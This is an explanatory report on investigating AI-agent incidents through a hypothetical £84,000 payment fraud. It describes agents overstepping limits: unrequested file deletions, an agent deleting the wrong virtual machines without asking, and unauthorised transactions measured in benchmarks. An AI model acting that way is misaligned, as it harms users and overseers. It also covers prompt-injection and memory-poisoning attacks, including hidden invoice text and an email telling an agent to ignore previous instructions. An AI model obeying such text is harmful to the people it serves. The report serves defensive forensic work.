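Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes one of the fuller records. A company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can obtain prompts, replies, tool calls and the text of tool results from Cowork and the coding agent Claude Code. For sessions on staff computers, Anthropic records each request on its own servers as it arrives, so an employee can't alter the record by editing local files. Anthropic keeps the transcripts for six years unless the company sets another period. The coverage is fairly new. Anthropic announced it in beta, as closing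 a gap, in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, and the transcripts don't cover activity from before recording began.

Anthropic records those sessions only while the customer has the Compliance API feature switched on. According to Anthropic's training course for administrators, nobody can fill in the gaps afterwards, and the ordinary audit logs contain no prompts or replies. Even with the feature on, the customer gets no transcript of a Claude Code session if the employee logged in with an API key (a code that lets software use the model directly) or ran the model through another firm's cloud. Claude Code does keep a plain-text copy on the user's machine, for 30 days by default.

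The central transcripts also leave out the model's reasoning and the system prompt, the instructions that the software places before the conversation. Project instruction files appear as ordinary "user" text, so someone investigating the £84,000 could mistake a line that a colleague added to a shared file for something the clerk typed. The transcripts also replace PDFs with a short placeholder. If the agent sent the invoice to the model as a PDF, the record would omit the hidden sentence in white text at the foot of the page. If a tool extracted the text first, the record should include that sentence, provided that it falls within the size limit.

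A separate stream of events from Cowork can show whether the user approved each tool call, rejected it, or had settings that let it run automatically, so it could show whether the clerk approved the change of bank details. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the stream also links every action to the prompt that triggered it. But the company receives the stream only if an administrator has set it up, and current versions omit the text of prompts and the inputs to tools by default. The company might then learn that the clerk approved a change to a supplier's record, but not which account number was on the screen.

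OpenAI's *Governance* lists prompts, responses, the user, the time and the model among the records a company can export from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Documentation from Elastic, whose software collects such logs, also mentions Codex's tool calls, as well as memory use and the triggers that start a run for other agents in a company's ChatGPT workspace. *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in April that the logs last up to 30 days and omit sessions that use an API key. OpenAI makes its own staff log in to Codex through the company workspace so that their activity is logged. With a 30-day limit, a company that had not been exporting its logs could easily have lost the clerk's session before the supplier rang.

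Microsoft stores the record of an AI interaction separately from the text of the conversation. The audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, identifies the user, the time, the files Copilot opened and any agents involved. Microsoft keeps this log for 180 days by default. For agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the log includes an identifier for the conversation but not the text. The company's own Microsoft retention policies cover the text, and the company can choose not to keep it. Some of these agents have their own identity, and Microsoft also records their sign-ins separately.

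### The evidence on the £84,000

If the company had switched on the available records and moved quickly, the evidence might be distributed like this.

| Holder | What it may have | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's computer | Transcript, memory files, settings, summaries of the reasoning | The exact context; the author of an edit made by hand |
| Deploying company | Payment log, the original invoice, central transcripts, approvals, endpoint records | The model's full reasoning; anything the clerk did on a private device |
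| Model's vendor | Input and output of each model call for a limited time; the model version | What happened on the computer; who was at the keyboard |
| Bank and supplier | The holder of the new account; whether the supplier really moved banks | Everything that passed between the clerk and the agent |

These records give an examiner a fair chance of recognising two of the innocent explanations. If the agent mixed up two suppliers, the account number should belong to the other firm, and the transcript should show the agent looking up the wrong record. If the clerk was careless, the records should show the clerk's broad instruction, the disabled approval step and a forged invoice with no hidden text.

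Hidden text is also easy to find in the original invoice, though the agent's records cannot show who put it there. The company's mail server might have the sender's address, but an address created just to send the invoice would not identify anyone.

The planted note is the hardest to deal with. The examiner might trace the account number to a memory file and find no tool call that wrote the note. The endpoint record might then show that a text editor saved the file under the clerk's login. That would be strong evidence that a person wrote the note, and reasonable evidence that the person was the clerk. It would not establish that the clerk knew the note was false, because an honest clerk could have written the same note after a call from a fraudster who posed as the supplier and claimed to have changed banks.

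## How can investigators tell a prompt injection from an employee's instruction?

Finding hidden text in the invoice doesn't show that the agent obeyed it. Agents sometimes read an injected instruction and carry on with the user's task. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) labelled the main cause of one act in each of 1,351 recorded agent runs. In one example, a tool returned an injected instruction but the agent did what the user had asked, so they labelled the user's request as the cause. The hidden text a clerk blames may likewise have had no effect.

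### Three ways to trace an act back to a text

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three types of method for finding the text that led to an agent's action. One follows dependencies between actions, working back from the harmful tool call through the earlier calls that supplied its inputs. In the clerk's case, investigators would trace the new account number from the payment to the supplier's record and then to the invoice.

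That trail is easy to follow because a number passes from one step to the next. But injected text can also trigger actions that exchange no data. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to download software from a web page and upload it to a code repository. Text on the page makes the agent register an attacker's access key and, some steps later, clear its working memory. The command to clear the memory takes no inputs, so a method that follows inputs can't connect it to the key or the page.

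Scoring methods estimate how much each piece of text contributed to the agent's harmful call. A language model assigns a probability to any possible next output, so an investigator can feed it the transcript piece by piece and track the probability of that call. Chen and colleagues score each piece by the change in the logarithm of this probability after the model reads it. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to read an email about a project, and the email tells the agent to send private address data to an outsider. The email scored highest of all the steps, and its highest-scoring passage told the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

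In a removal test, the investigator removes a suspect text from the agent's input and checks whether the act still happens. The investigator can run the agent again without the text or, using less computation, calculate how much less probable the recorded act becomes.

Chen and colleagues compared piece-by-piece scoring with this kind of removal, which needs less computation. They used 231 unsafe acts from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which outside material carries injected instructions. Removal ranked the labelled cause first in 60 per cent of cases and scoring did so in 35 per cent. On 409 runs from the same source in which the agent did its proper task, scoring did better, at 62 per cent against 37 for removal. An investigator who doesn't yet know whether the agent was obeying the clerk or an attacker can't use these figures to choose a method. Both methods were deliberately simple,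 and the labels were produced by language models and checked by people. Still, a method that ranks the wrong cause first in about four cases in ten is a poor basis for dismissing or clearing someone.

Removing a text can also mislead investigators when either of two texts would have been enough on its own. Suppose the invoice contained a hidden instruction and the agent's memory contained a note with the same false account number. If the investigator removes either one, the payment still goes through because of the other, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method called CAR that looks for this kind of overlap by re-running the agent and dividing the credit between events. With only two suspect texts, the investigator can try all four combinations, running each several times because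 the agent varies between runs. These runs require the exact context and the same version of the model, and the company may have neither.

### Influence and permission

Even a perfect trace would show only which text influenced the agent's action, and outside text influences legitimate payments too. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. That number has to influence the transfer, but the user, not the tool, chose Alice.

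One test used a removal-based score, which compared how much support an action had from the user's request with how much it had from outside text. In each of 24 sets of matched cases, a necessary detail, such as the account number, came from the user in one version and from a legitimate tool in another. The action and the user's permission stayed the same. Moving the detail to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 sets, whichever of two models calculated the score. On average, this changed the score more than switching to an action the user had not authorised, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. A cut-off that flagged no legitimate actions caught only 25 per cent of the unauthorised ones with one model and 37.5 per cent with the other.

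The clerk's agent takes account numbers from invoices and stored records every week, so a removal test would show that the honest payments also depend on outside text. Some security products have the same problem. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes one that checks whether the agent would still make a tool call if outside text had less influence on it. When Ahad and colleagues tried it on their matched cases, it blocked 47 per cent of the authorised actions and 36 per cent of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If a product like this had flagged the £84,000, that would be very weak evidence of an injection, and the absence of a flag would be equally weak evidence against the clerk.

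### How AgentTracer works

AgentTracer (Yao and colleagues, October 2026) compares what the agent did with what the user authorised. It treats a departure from the user's request as a prompt injection if the departure began with outside text.

The investigator gives AgentTracer the agent's logs and a description of the harmful act, in this case the change to the supplier's bank details. AgentTracer finds the matching tool call and extracts the part of the log between that call and the last user request before it. If several calls match, it starts with the most recent. It ignores failed calls because they can't have been part of the harm.

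It then builds a graph of the agent's decisions. The points are the user's request and whatever entered the agent's context, such as the invoice and the supplier's record. Each successful tool call is a line from whatever prompted it to whatever it fetched or changed. A language model reads the agent's reasoning just before each call to find out what prompted the call. If the agent had written that the invoice contained a request for a correction before payment, a line would run from the invoice to the supplier's record. Using the agent's reasoning also lets AgentTracer connect actions that exchange no data, such as the command to clear the memory.

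The next step is to work out what the user authorised. AgentTracer breaks the request into tasks and assigns each to one of 11 kinds of operation, such as reading, updating or sending. General rules fill in what the user left unsaid. For example, someone who asks an agent to send a report has also allowed it to find and read the report. A request can also leave details to a document. When a user says "pay the bill in bill.txt", the file may supply the payee and the amount, but it can't add other tasks. By the same reasoning, when a clerk says "clear the week's invoices", the agent may take payees and amounts from the invoices, but the clerk hasn't authorised it to follow an instruction in an invoice to change the company's supplier records.

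AgentTracer checks each of the agent's decisions against this authorisation in three respects:

- **Action:** whether the user asked for this operation, or the task needed it.
- **Target:** whether the agent acted on the right file, person or account.
- **Constraint:** whether it kept to conditions such as an amount or a required confirmation.

A decision counts as a departure if, for every task in the request, it fails at least one of these tests. Changing the bank details fails on the action. If the clerk had said "make the supplier records match the invoices", the change would probably have passed, and AgentTracer would have found no departure. That would be correct in the careless version of the case, where the invoice was an ordinary forgery with no hidden instruction.

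Finally, AgentTracer follows the departures backwards from the harmful act to the point where they began. If they began with material from outside, it reports an injection and gives the log line where that material came in. Otherwise, including when there were no departures, it doesn't report an injection. Yao and colleagues say that a departure without an outside source may be a misunderstanding or an error by the agent.

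### How well it works

The main test used 600 logs of successful injections, half from each of two collections of attacks. The logs covered tasks such as shopping, finance and managing code. Yao and colleagues mixed them into five months of ordinary records containing 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. In 94.17 per cent of cases, AgentTracer identified the exact line where the injected text entered. On average, 93.56 per cent of the tool calls in its reconstructed chain belonged to the attack, and the chain included about 90 per cent of the attack's tool calls.

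In a smaller comparison on 100 attacks, it found the right line in 94 cases, and the best of seven alternatives found it in 76. Two of the alternatives, the general-purpose agents Codex and OpenClaw, just read the logs and found the right line in 70 and 69 cases. A company that asks its usual agent to explain an incident might therefore get the wrong source in about three cases out of ten. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the specialised alternatives from published descriptions, which may have made them perform worse.

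These are good results for finding an injection the investigator already knows is there. Every log in the main test contained one, so a program that always answered "injection" would have detected every one. The clerk's employer also needs to know how often AgentTracer reports an injection when there wasn't one, because that error could let a thief escape blame.

The closest evidence comes from 100 logs without injections. In these, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate decisions (3.5 per cent) as departures from the request. It also found 25 real departures, which were the agent's own mistakes. The researchers didn't run the final step on these logs, so they didn't measure how many such mistakes it would label as injections.

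AgentTracer would probably report some of the agent's own mistakes as injections, because its final rule depends on where a text came from and doesn't require the text to contain an instruction. Suppose the agent reads a genuine invoice from one supplier and mistakenly enters its account number in another supplier's record. The mistake begins with an outside document, so AgentTracer could report an injection although nobody attacked anything. An investigator can guard against this by checking whether the invoice contains an instruction.

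AgentTracer also relies on the agent's reasoning, which the company may not have. When the researchers replaced the graph of decisions with one that only linked tool calls in chronological order, accuracy in locating the injection fell from 91 to 74 per cent.

### The poisoned policy document

Injected text can arrive before the day it causes harm. The team behind the Alice and Mallory example had studied this slower kind of attack in *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, May 2026). They set up three agents that together wrote reports for a company's board and shared a store of 90 ordinary policy documents. The researchers then added another document that looked like a company policy but led the agents to put customers' identification numbers in the reports, against data protection rules.

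They tried 70 such documents, some with medical records instead of financial ones. A safety filter trained to spot poisoned memory flagged none of them. Of the 70, 65 made the agents break the rule more often than they did without the document, and in 59 of those cases the agent cited the document in its reasoning as its authority.

The researchers then applied three log-based methods to 64 cases of confirmed harm. The methods came from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues for finding which agent or step caused a failure. The correct answer in every case was the poisoned memory.

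| Method | Answers in the 64 cases |
|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | Memory in 32, model in 32 |
| Narrow the log down by halves | Model in all 64 |
| Read the log step by step | "Memory ambiguous" in all 64 |

The abstract of Ahad and colleagues' paper says that the attribution system confidently blamed the model in all 64 failures, but only one of the three methods did so. The step-by-step method at least raised the possibility of a memory problem. The methods weren't very reliable even on ordinary failures, where their accuracy was 53.5 per cent. A company that believed the second method's result would retrain or replace a sound model, while the document stayed in the store and caused the same harm in the next report.

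The paper also offers a theorem that any set of logs from a sound model with a poisoned memory could also have come from a faulty model with a clean memory, so an auditor who examines only the model can't tell the two apart. The proof replaces the poisoned document with harmless filler and adjusts the model until it breaks the rule just as often. It then treats the two sets of logs as identical because the safety filters pass both documents.

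The theorem is a good reason to keep investigating after the vendor has examined the model, but it doesn't show that the cause can't be found. The logs in the proof include the text that the agents retrieved, and a person who read that text could notice that one document leads to customer numbers in reports and the other doesn't.

Ahad and colleagues used a removal test to find the document that caused the harm. They took documents out of the store one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and ran the agents again without each one. They treated the first document whose removal stopped the harm as the cause. In the final version of the test, they repeated runs and took a majority vote to allow for chance. The test found the right document in 21 of 24 attacks where the harm could be reproduced, and did not flag any document in 14 harmless scenarios. In the three attacks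 it missed, the model kept producing patients' identifiers after the document was removed, because it was repeating a pattern from its own earlier reports.

These figures come from the sixth attempt, after the researchers had adjusted the procedure several times, and two of the earlier attempts produced a false alarm. Fourteen scenarios is also a small sample. A test with a 10 per cent false alarm rate would still have about a 23 per cent chance of producing none in 14 scenarios. But the general approach is sound, and it is more useful to an employer than asking broadly whether the model is to blame.

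None of this shows who added the document. The attack needs only permission to upload files to the shared store, and Ahad and colleagues note that companies routinely give compliance staff this permission. The store in the experiment did not record where documents came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store a text from authority to instruct an agent, and advises analysts to identify the step at which a stored text gained that authority. Identifying that step would help explain how the agent came to treat a file in a shared folder as company policy. The uploader might be an attacker, or an employee who had been sent a false policy and filed it in good faith.

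### When the employee is the attacker

Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker can put text in outside material but can't change the user's request or the logs. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker is a stranger, but a dishonest clerk writes the request and may be able to edit any logs stored on their own computer.

Even if the logs are intact, AgentTracer's rules can give the same result for an innocent clerk and a guilty one. Applying them to different versions of the £84,000 payment would probably give these findings:

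| AgentTracer's finding | Innocent clerk | Guilty clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Injection from the invoice | A stranger hid the text | The clerk hid the text |
| No departure from the request | The clerk believed a fraudster's letter and ordered the change | The clerk ordered the change in order to steal |
| Departure that began in the agent's memory, so no injection reported | A colleague wrote the false note | The clerk wrote the false note |

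If the clerk tells the agent to replace the supplier's account number with a particular new one, the change matches the request exactly. AgentTracer would correctly report no injection. But because it uses the request as its standard of legitimacy, it can't detect when the request itself is the crime. An employer could also wrongly treat the absence of an injection as proof against the clerk, who may have been deceived by a letter before the agent was involved.

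A finding of prompt injection is more likely than any other to excuse a guilty employee. If the clerk wrote the hidden text, AgentTracer could still locate it in the invoice and correctly reconstruct everything the agent did because of it, and a removal test would correctly show that the payment depended on it. Neither result would be evidence that the clerk was a victim, although a report headed "prompt injection" might give that impression.

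When the departure began with a memory entry, Yao and colleagues suggest searching earlier sessions for the tool call that created or changed that entry. In an exploratory trial on 45 attacks that carried over between sessions, the search found the original injection more than 85 per cent of the time, though they considered the sample too small for a general conclusion. The search would also miss an entry that somebody typed in by hand.

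### Who wrote the text

Once investigators have found the text that misdirected the agent, the rest of the work is closer to an ordinary fraud inquiry. They have to establish who wrote the text, when and from which account, and who gained from it.

Investigators need the right version of a document to establish when instructions were added to it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case from Shapira and colleagues in which an agent's memory contained a link to an online document that other people could edit. Someone later added harmful instructions to the document, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and sent unauthorised emails. Anyone who approved the link before that edit would have approved a harmless document. An investigator could find the link in the agent's memory, but would need the document's edit history to learn who added the instructions and when.

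The investigator can compare copies of the invoice. If the copy on the company's mail server contains the hidden text, the text was there when the invoice arrived. If only the copy in the shared folder contains it, somebody with access to the folder probably added it later. That could be the clerk or anyone else in the accounts department.

A user account can connect a text to its author more directly. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes software that finds injected text in a larger body of material. In one experiment, attackers disguised an injected instruction as product reviews, split across three consecutive reviews, and the software identified the contaminated ones. The purpose was to identify the malicious users responsible, which works on a shopping site because every review is tied to an account. Investigators can do something similar with a shared folder that has individual logins, but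 not with an invoice from an unknown email address.

A name in the text is weak evidence of who wrote it. One standard attack used to test *AttriGuard* is disguised as an important message from the user and ends with the user's name. If the agent's context contains an order to change the bank details, signed with the clerk's name, the investigator has to check whether it came from the clerk's own chat with the agent or from inside a document. Otherwise the company could punish the clerk for an order that someone else forged.

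The writer's knowledge can be more informative. Another attack in those tests mentions the agent's available tools. If the text in the invoice used the internal name of the company's payment tool, its author had probably seen the system or spoken to someone who had. That would make a random fraudster less likely, but it would point equally to the clerk's colleagues, former staff and the firm that installed the software. Text that any company's agent could have followed fits an outsider better, especially if other companies received the same invoice.

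Finally, investigators can ask who gained. The bank can name the holder of the new account and may know whether other victims have reported it. Some outsiders profit from misdirecting agents. Ahad and colleagues cite a Microsoft investigation that found 31 companies in 14 industries planting text in the memory of AI assistants. If the harm is a deleted database or a rule broken in a board report, there may be no money to trace, so it matters even more who wrote the instruction.

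The strongest evidence against the clerk would be a draft of the hidden sentence on the clerk's computer, saved before the invoice arrived. The draft would be hard to explain innocently if only the clerk used that computer. Finding no draft would count only slightly in the clerk's favour, because the company can't search the clerk's private devices.

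## How can investigators tell a model error from an employee's instruction?

If the invoice contains no hidden text, the clerk can still say that the agent made a mistake. An investigator should take this claim seriously, because agents have destroyed work that their users had told them to leave alone.

### Accidents nobody asked for

In September 2026, news spread that a software developer had lost 48,218 working files in under two minutes. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had asked the coding agent Claude Code to repair some programs for analysing stock-options data, and had told it to work on copies and not to touch the originals. Ten of the eleven repairs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 junctions, a Windows feature that looks like an ordinary folder but points to another place on the computer. These junctions pointed to the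 live files. When the agent cleared out the test folder, it followed them and deleted what it found there.

The only evidence for this story is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* only repeats TechRadar's report. But an examiner could check a story like this fairly easily by making a dummy folder with a junction in it, running the recorded deletion command and seeing whether the files the junction points to survive. That test doesn't need the language model, so it should give the same result every time.

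William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he came back to a message from Claude admitting that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox.

A third case could more easily lead to an employee being blamed, because the user really had ordered a deletion. OpenAI's safety report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol describes a user who authorised the model to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. An investigator who knew only that the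 user had asked for three machines to be deleted, and that three machines had lost work, might not look further.

### How often agents do unrequested harm

These accidents, like the PocketOS deletion, show that the excuse can be true but not how often it is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) has the same limitation, because it analyses reports from people whose agents had already damaged files. In 39 per cent of the reports the agent had deleted something, and 42 per cent involved harm outside the project. The study's figures on whether users noticed the harm are more useful to an investigator. In the reports that included this information, 83 per cent of users noticed immediately, 10 per cent noticed later and 8 per cent remained unaware. An employee who reports damage weeks late may therefore not have known about it earlier.

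Several teams have measured how often agents overstep in tests, with very different results. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 harmless tasks, each with a trap that a careful agent would avoid. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that also holds the only copy of some live passwords, and three of the four products tested deleted that copy. Over about 7,500 runs, agents went beyond the request in 0.2 to 27.7 per cent of cases, depending on the product and the model. The software around the model mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1 per cent inside OpenHands, which stops to ask more often. These rates include reading private files as well as deleting things. When people rechecked a sample, they agreed with only about three quarters of the violations that the automatic judge had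 flagged.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed the task but also did unrequested harm in 58.2 per cent of cases. In one example, the user wants a script that adds one file to another and is safe to run twice. The agent makes it safe to run again by emptying the file it copied from. But the researchers had searched for wordings that led weaker models to cause harm, and kept only the tasks where they found one. The result shows that newer models often repeat older models' mistakes on such tasks, but it doesn't estimate how often they cause harm in ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, at 72 per cent, although Anthropic had reported that it was substantially less reckless than its predecessor. The test did not include the predecessor, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's report.

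*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), another test of coding agents, found that they changed unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of file-management tasks.

The most relevant test for the clerk is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave models office tasks that they could complete safely, but with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records. In the tests for unauthorised transactions, GPT-5.6 Sol made such a transaction in 38.0 per cent of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 6.8 per cent. When OpenAI also gave the models its rules on when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 7.4 and 4.3 per cent. Without those rules, destructive acts were rarer, at 2.9 per cent for Sol and zero for Astra. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates in normal use should be much lower.

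The same document comes closest to giving a normal rate. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent and had both models redo the last step of each. An automatic monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 of Sol's runs (about 1 in 740) and 34 of Astra's (about 1 in 1,600). Such behaviour includes switching off a monitoring system as well as deleting cloud data without asking, so the rate for destruction alone must be lower. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for paying invoices or other office work.

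### Running the agent again

OpenAI obtained those figures by replay, which means running a model again on a recorded context. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replay as a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave across many conversations. An investigator can use it on a single incident by rerunning the clerk's session several hundred times and counting how often the £84,000 goes to the wrong account.

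A replay is of little use unless it reproduces the conditions of the original session. The investigator needs the exact version of the model and its settings, the company's rules for the agent, the standing instructions as they were that afternoon, and every message and invoice. The supplier records must show the old bank details again. The agent needs the same tools and permissions, but connected to a copy of the payment system so that the replay doesn't send another £84,000.

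Small differences in the text an agent is given can change what it does. Qu and colleagues tested pairs of tasks that were identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. With the model GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, removing the paragraph raised the rate of overstepping from 0 to 17.1 per cent. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger test where other features of the tasks also varied. If the company tightened its rules for agents after the theft and the investigator replays the session under the new rules, the agent may look more reliable than it was.

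The environment outside the model is also hard to reproduce in a replay. OpenAI uses another language model to imitate the tools' replies, and gives it access to a copy of the code and to earlier tool replies. To check the realism, OpenAI showed a judge model the real session beside the replay and asked which was real. The judge picked GPT-6 Astra's replay 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of replays, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. A model that suspects a test may behave more carefully than it did at work, which would make a genuine error look rarer than it was.

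The runs will differ even if the investigator holds fixed everything they can control. Gruber and Hilgert could not get OpenClaw, the assistant they examined, to behave exactly the same way twice. When they asked it for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. They attribute the differences to chance, changes in the context, and outside services, which may reply differently from one run to the next. The files that ordinary program code writes, such as settings, stayed the same across their runs.

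Testing an agent on a simplified copy of the data can hide its errors. According to TechRadar, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried an OpenClaw agent on a small test inbox and found that it worked as intended. On her real inbox, it deleted and archived hundreds of emails while she told it to stop. An investigator who replayed the clerk's session with five invoices instead of the original 60 could wrongly conclude that the agent does not make such mistakes.

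The result also depends on where the replay starts. A replay from the clerk's request shows how likely the whole chain of events was, while one from just before the payment shows only how likely the last step was once the agent had already gone wrong. A web page called *Claude Code*, which summarises Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes replays of the second kind. Anthropic took real sessions in which a model had acted destructively and cut each one off just before the act. When Claude Opus 4.6 continued from its own sessions, it acted destructively only about 40 per cent of the time, so a single replay would more often than not have shown no destructive act, even though the model had committed one in the original session.

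### From replay to probability

Suppose the transcript contains only the clerk's request to clear the invoices, and the money for one invoice went to a small cleaning firm whose own invoice was in the same batch. The agent could have mixed up the two invoices. But the clerk could also have told the agent to use the cleaning firm's account, then deleted that instruction from the transcript.

The investigator replays the session 300 times as recorded, and the agent makes the harmful payment in 6 runs (2 per cent). The investigator then adds the suspected order and replays the session another 300 times, and the agent makes the payment in 225 runs (75 per cent). The likelihood ratio is 75 divided by 2, or 37.5, which means the payment is 37.5 times as probable with the order as without it.

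It would be easy to read this as odds of 37.5 to 1 against the clerk, but that would leave out how rare such orders are. Suppose that, before anyone knew about the payment, the odds that a session like this contained a secret order were 1 to 200. The calculation is then:

odds after the replay = 1/200 × 37.5 = 0.1875

probability = 0.1875 / (1 + 0.1875) ≈ 16 per cent

If 100 of 20,100 similar sessions contained a secret order, the agent would make the harmful payment in 75 of those 100 and in 400 of the other 20,000. Only 75 of the 475 harmful payments, about 16 per cent, would come from a secret order. The clerk is therefore probably innocent, even though a secret order makes the payment far more likely.

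Now suppose the owner of the cleaning firm is the clerk's relative, and that this would be 1,000 times as likely if the clerk directed the payment as it would be if the agent made a mistake. The odds that the clerk directed it rise from 0.1875 to 187.5, a probability of about 99.5 per cent. This evidence, which comes from ordinary detective work, shifts the odds much more than the replay did.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds, and the investigator may have little evidence for them. Odds of 1 to 200 are rather high, because they imply that about one session in 200 contains a concealed order to steal.

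| Odds of a secret order before the payment | Probability after the replay | Probability after tracing the relative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 16% | 99.5% |
| 1 to 2,000 | 1.8% | 95% |
| 1 to 20,000 | 0.2% | 65% |

The starting odds must also leave out the payment itself. If an investigator raises them because £84,000 is missing, and then multiplies them by 37.5 because the agent sent it, the investigator has counted the payment twice.

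The other numbers are uncertain too. Six harmful payments in 300 runs are consistent with a true rate between about 0.9 and 4.3 per cent, so the 16 per cent probability could be anywhere from 8 to 29 per cent. The 75 per cent comes from wording that the investigator made up, because nobody has the clerk's actual order. If the clerk had only hinted, the agent might have made the payment in 20 per cent of runs. The likelihood ratio would then be 10, and the probability about 5 per cent. Replay is therefore weaker evidence against an employee who hints than against one who gives a plain order.

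The figure of 1,000 for the relative needs just as much care. If the relative had openly supplied the company for years and was one of 20 suppliers in that week's batch, a random mix-up would reach the relative's account about one time in 20. The finding would then be at most 20 times as likely if the employee had directed the agent as if the agent had made a random error, and the probability that the employee directed it would be no more than about 79 per cent.

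Replay, like a removal test, can't show who supplied a text. If the order were still in the agent's memory as a note, the percentages would be the same whether the clerk, a colleague or a fraudster had written it.

### Errors too rare to repeat

If the agent never makes the harmful payment in 300 replays of the recorded session, the original payment may still have been a mistake. An agent that makes this mistake 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 replays without making it. The 300 clean replays therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 1 per cent. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean replays.

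This matters because the calculation is very sensitive to rates that replay cannot measure. Three hundred runs without an error are compatible with an error rate of either 1 per cent or 1 in 10,000. With starting odds of 1 to 200 and the same 75 per cent rate for an explicit order, the probability that there was a secret order is 27 per cent at the higher error rate and 97 per cent at the lower one.

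A rare error can still be a more likely explanation than a secret order from the clerk. A company whose agents handle 50,000 sessions a year should expect about five errors of a kind that happens once in 10,000 sessions. The investigator is looking at this session because money went missing, so the 10,000-to-one odds against such an error do not by themselves implicate the clerk. The relevant comparison is between those five errors and the number of secret orders expected in the same year. If the company would expect only one such order in ten years, a mistake is by far the more likely explanation.

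The error here is to treat the small chance that an innocent person would face this evidence as the chance that the person is innocent. Statisticians call this the prosecutor's fallacy.

### When the original model is no longer available

Vendors often replace their models, so a company that discovers a loss months later may find that the model involved is no longer available. Investigators can test the vendor's current model instead, but it can behave very differently. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same website as the summary of Anthropic's tests, reports failure rates of 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview on one test of destructive behaviour.

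A difference like this could reverse the conclusion about the clerk. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions between five and six times less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's workplace tests without the approval rules. Suppose the clerk's agent ran on Sol, but the investigator replayed the session on Astra and the error rate fell by the same proportion, from 2 per cent to about 0.36 per cent. If both models obeyed the explicit order equally often, the probability of a secret order would rise from 16 per cent to about 51 per cent, although nothing about the clerk had changed.

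The vendor can also change the model version while keeping the same product name, as OpenAI notes about the older models in its comparisons. An investigator who can't get the right version can still use the vendor's earlier measurements and other customers' reports of the same fault. The investigator can also test an ordinary command, as in the test on junctions. But if the fault doesn't recur in a replay on a newer model, that should be treated as very weak evidence against the clerk.

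### Signs that favour an error

A match with a known failure pattern is probably the best sign of a model error. In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, and the AI Incident Database lists a case involving the user Matt Shumer. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who explains that the model tries to point HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then mistakenly deletes the personal folder itself. According to Sottiaux, this most commonly happens when the user has given the agent full access and switched off the protections that would confine it. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says that it almost always happens in that mode, which is a stronger claim than the one Willison quotes.

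If an employee loses files in this way, and the log shows the agent changing HOME just before the deletion, the innocent explanation becomes much more believable. But a dishonest employee could also exploit a published fault by giving the agent full access, turning off the protections and waiting. Innocent-looking wording could make a deletion more likely. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms (2026)* examined 437 altered requests that had led Claude 4.5 Haiku to cause harm. Of these, 100 stressed a clean or tidy result, for example by asking for only the final file to remain, and the agent deleted things to achieve it. An employee who wanted a folder gone could ask for it to be "tidy" without mentioning deletion. It would help to know when the employee changed the settings, and whether that was usual for them.

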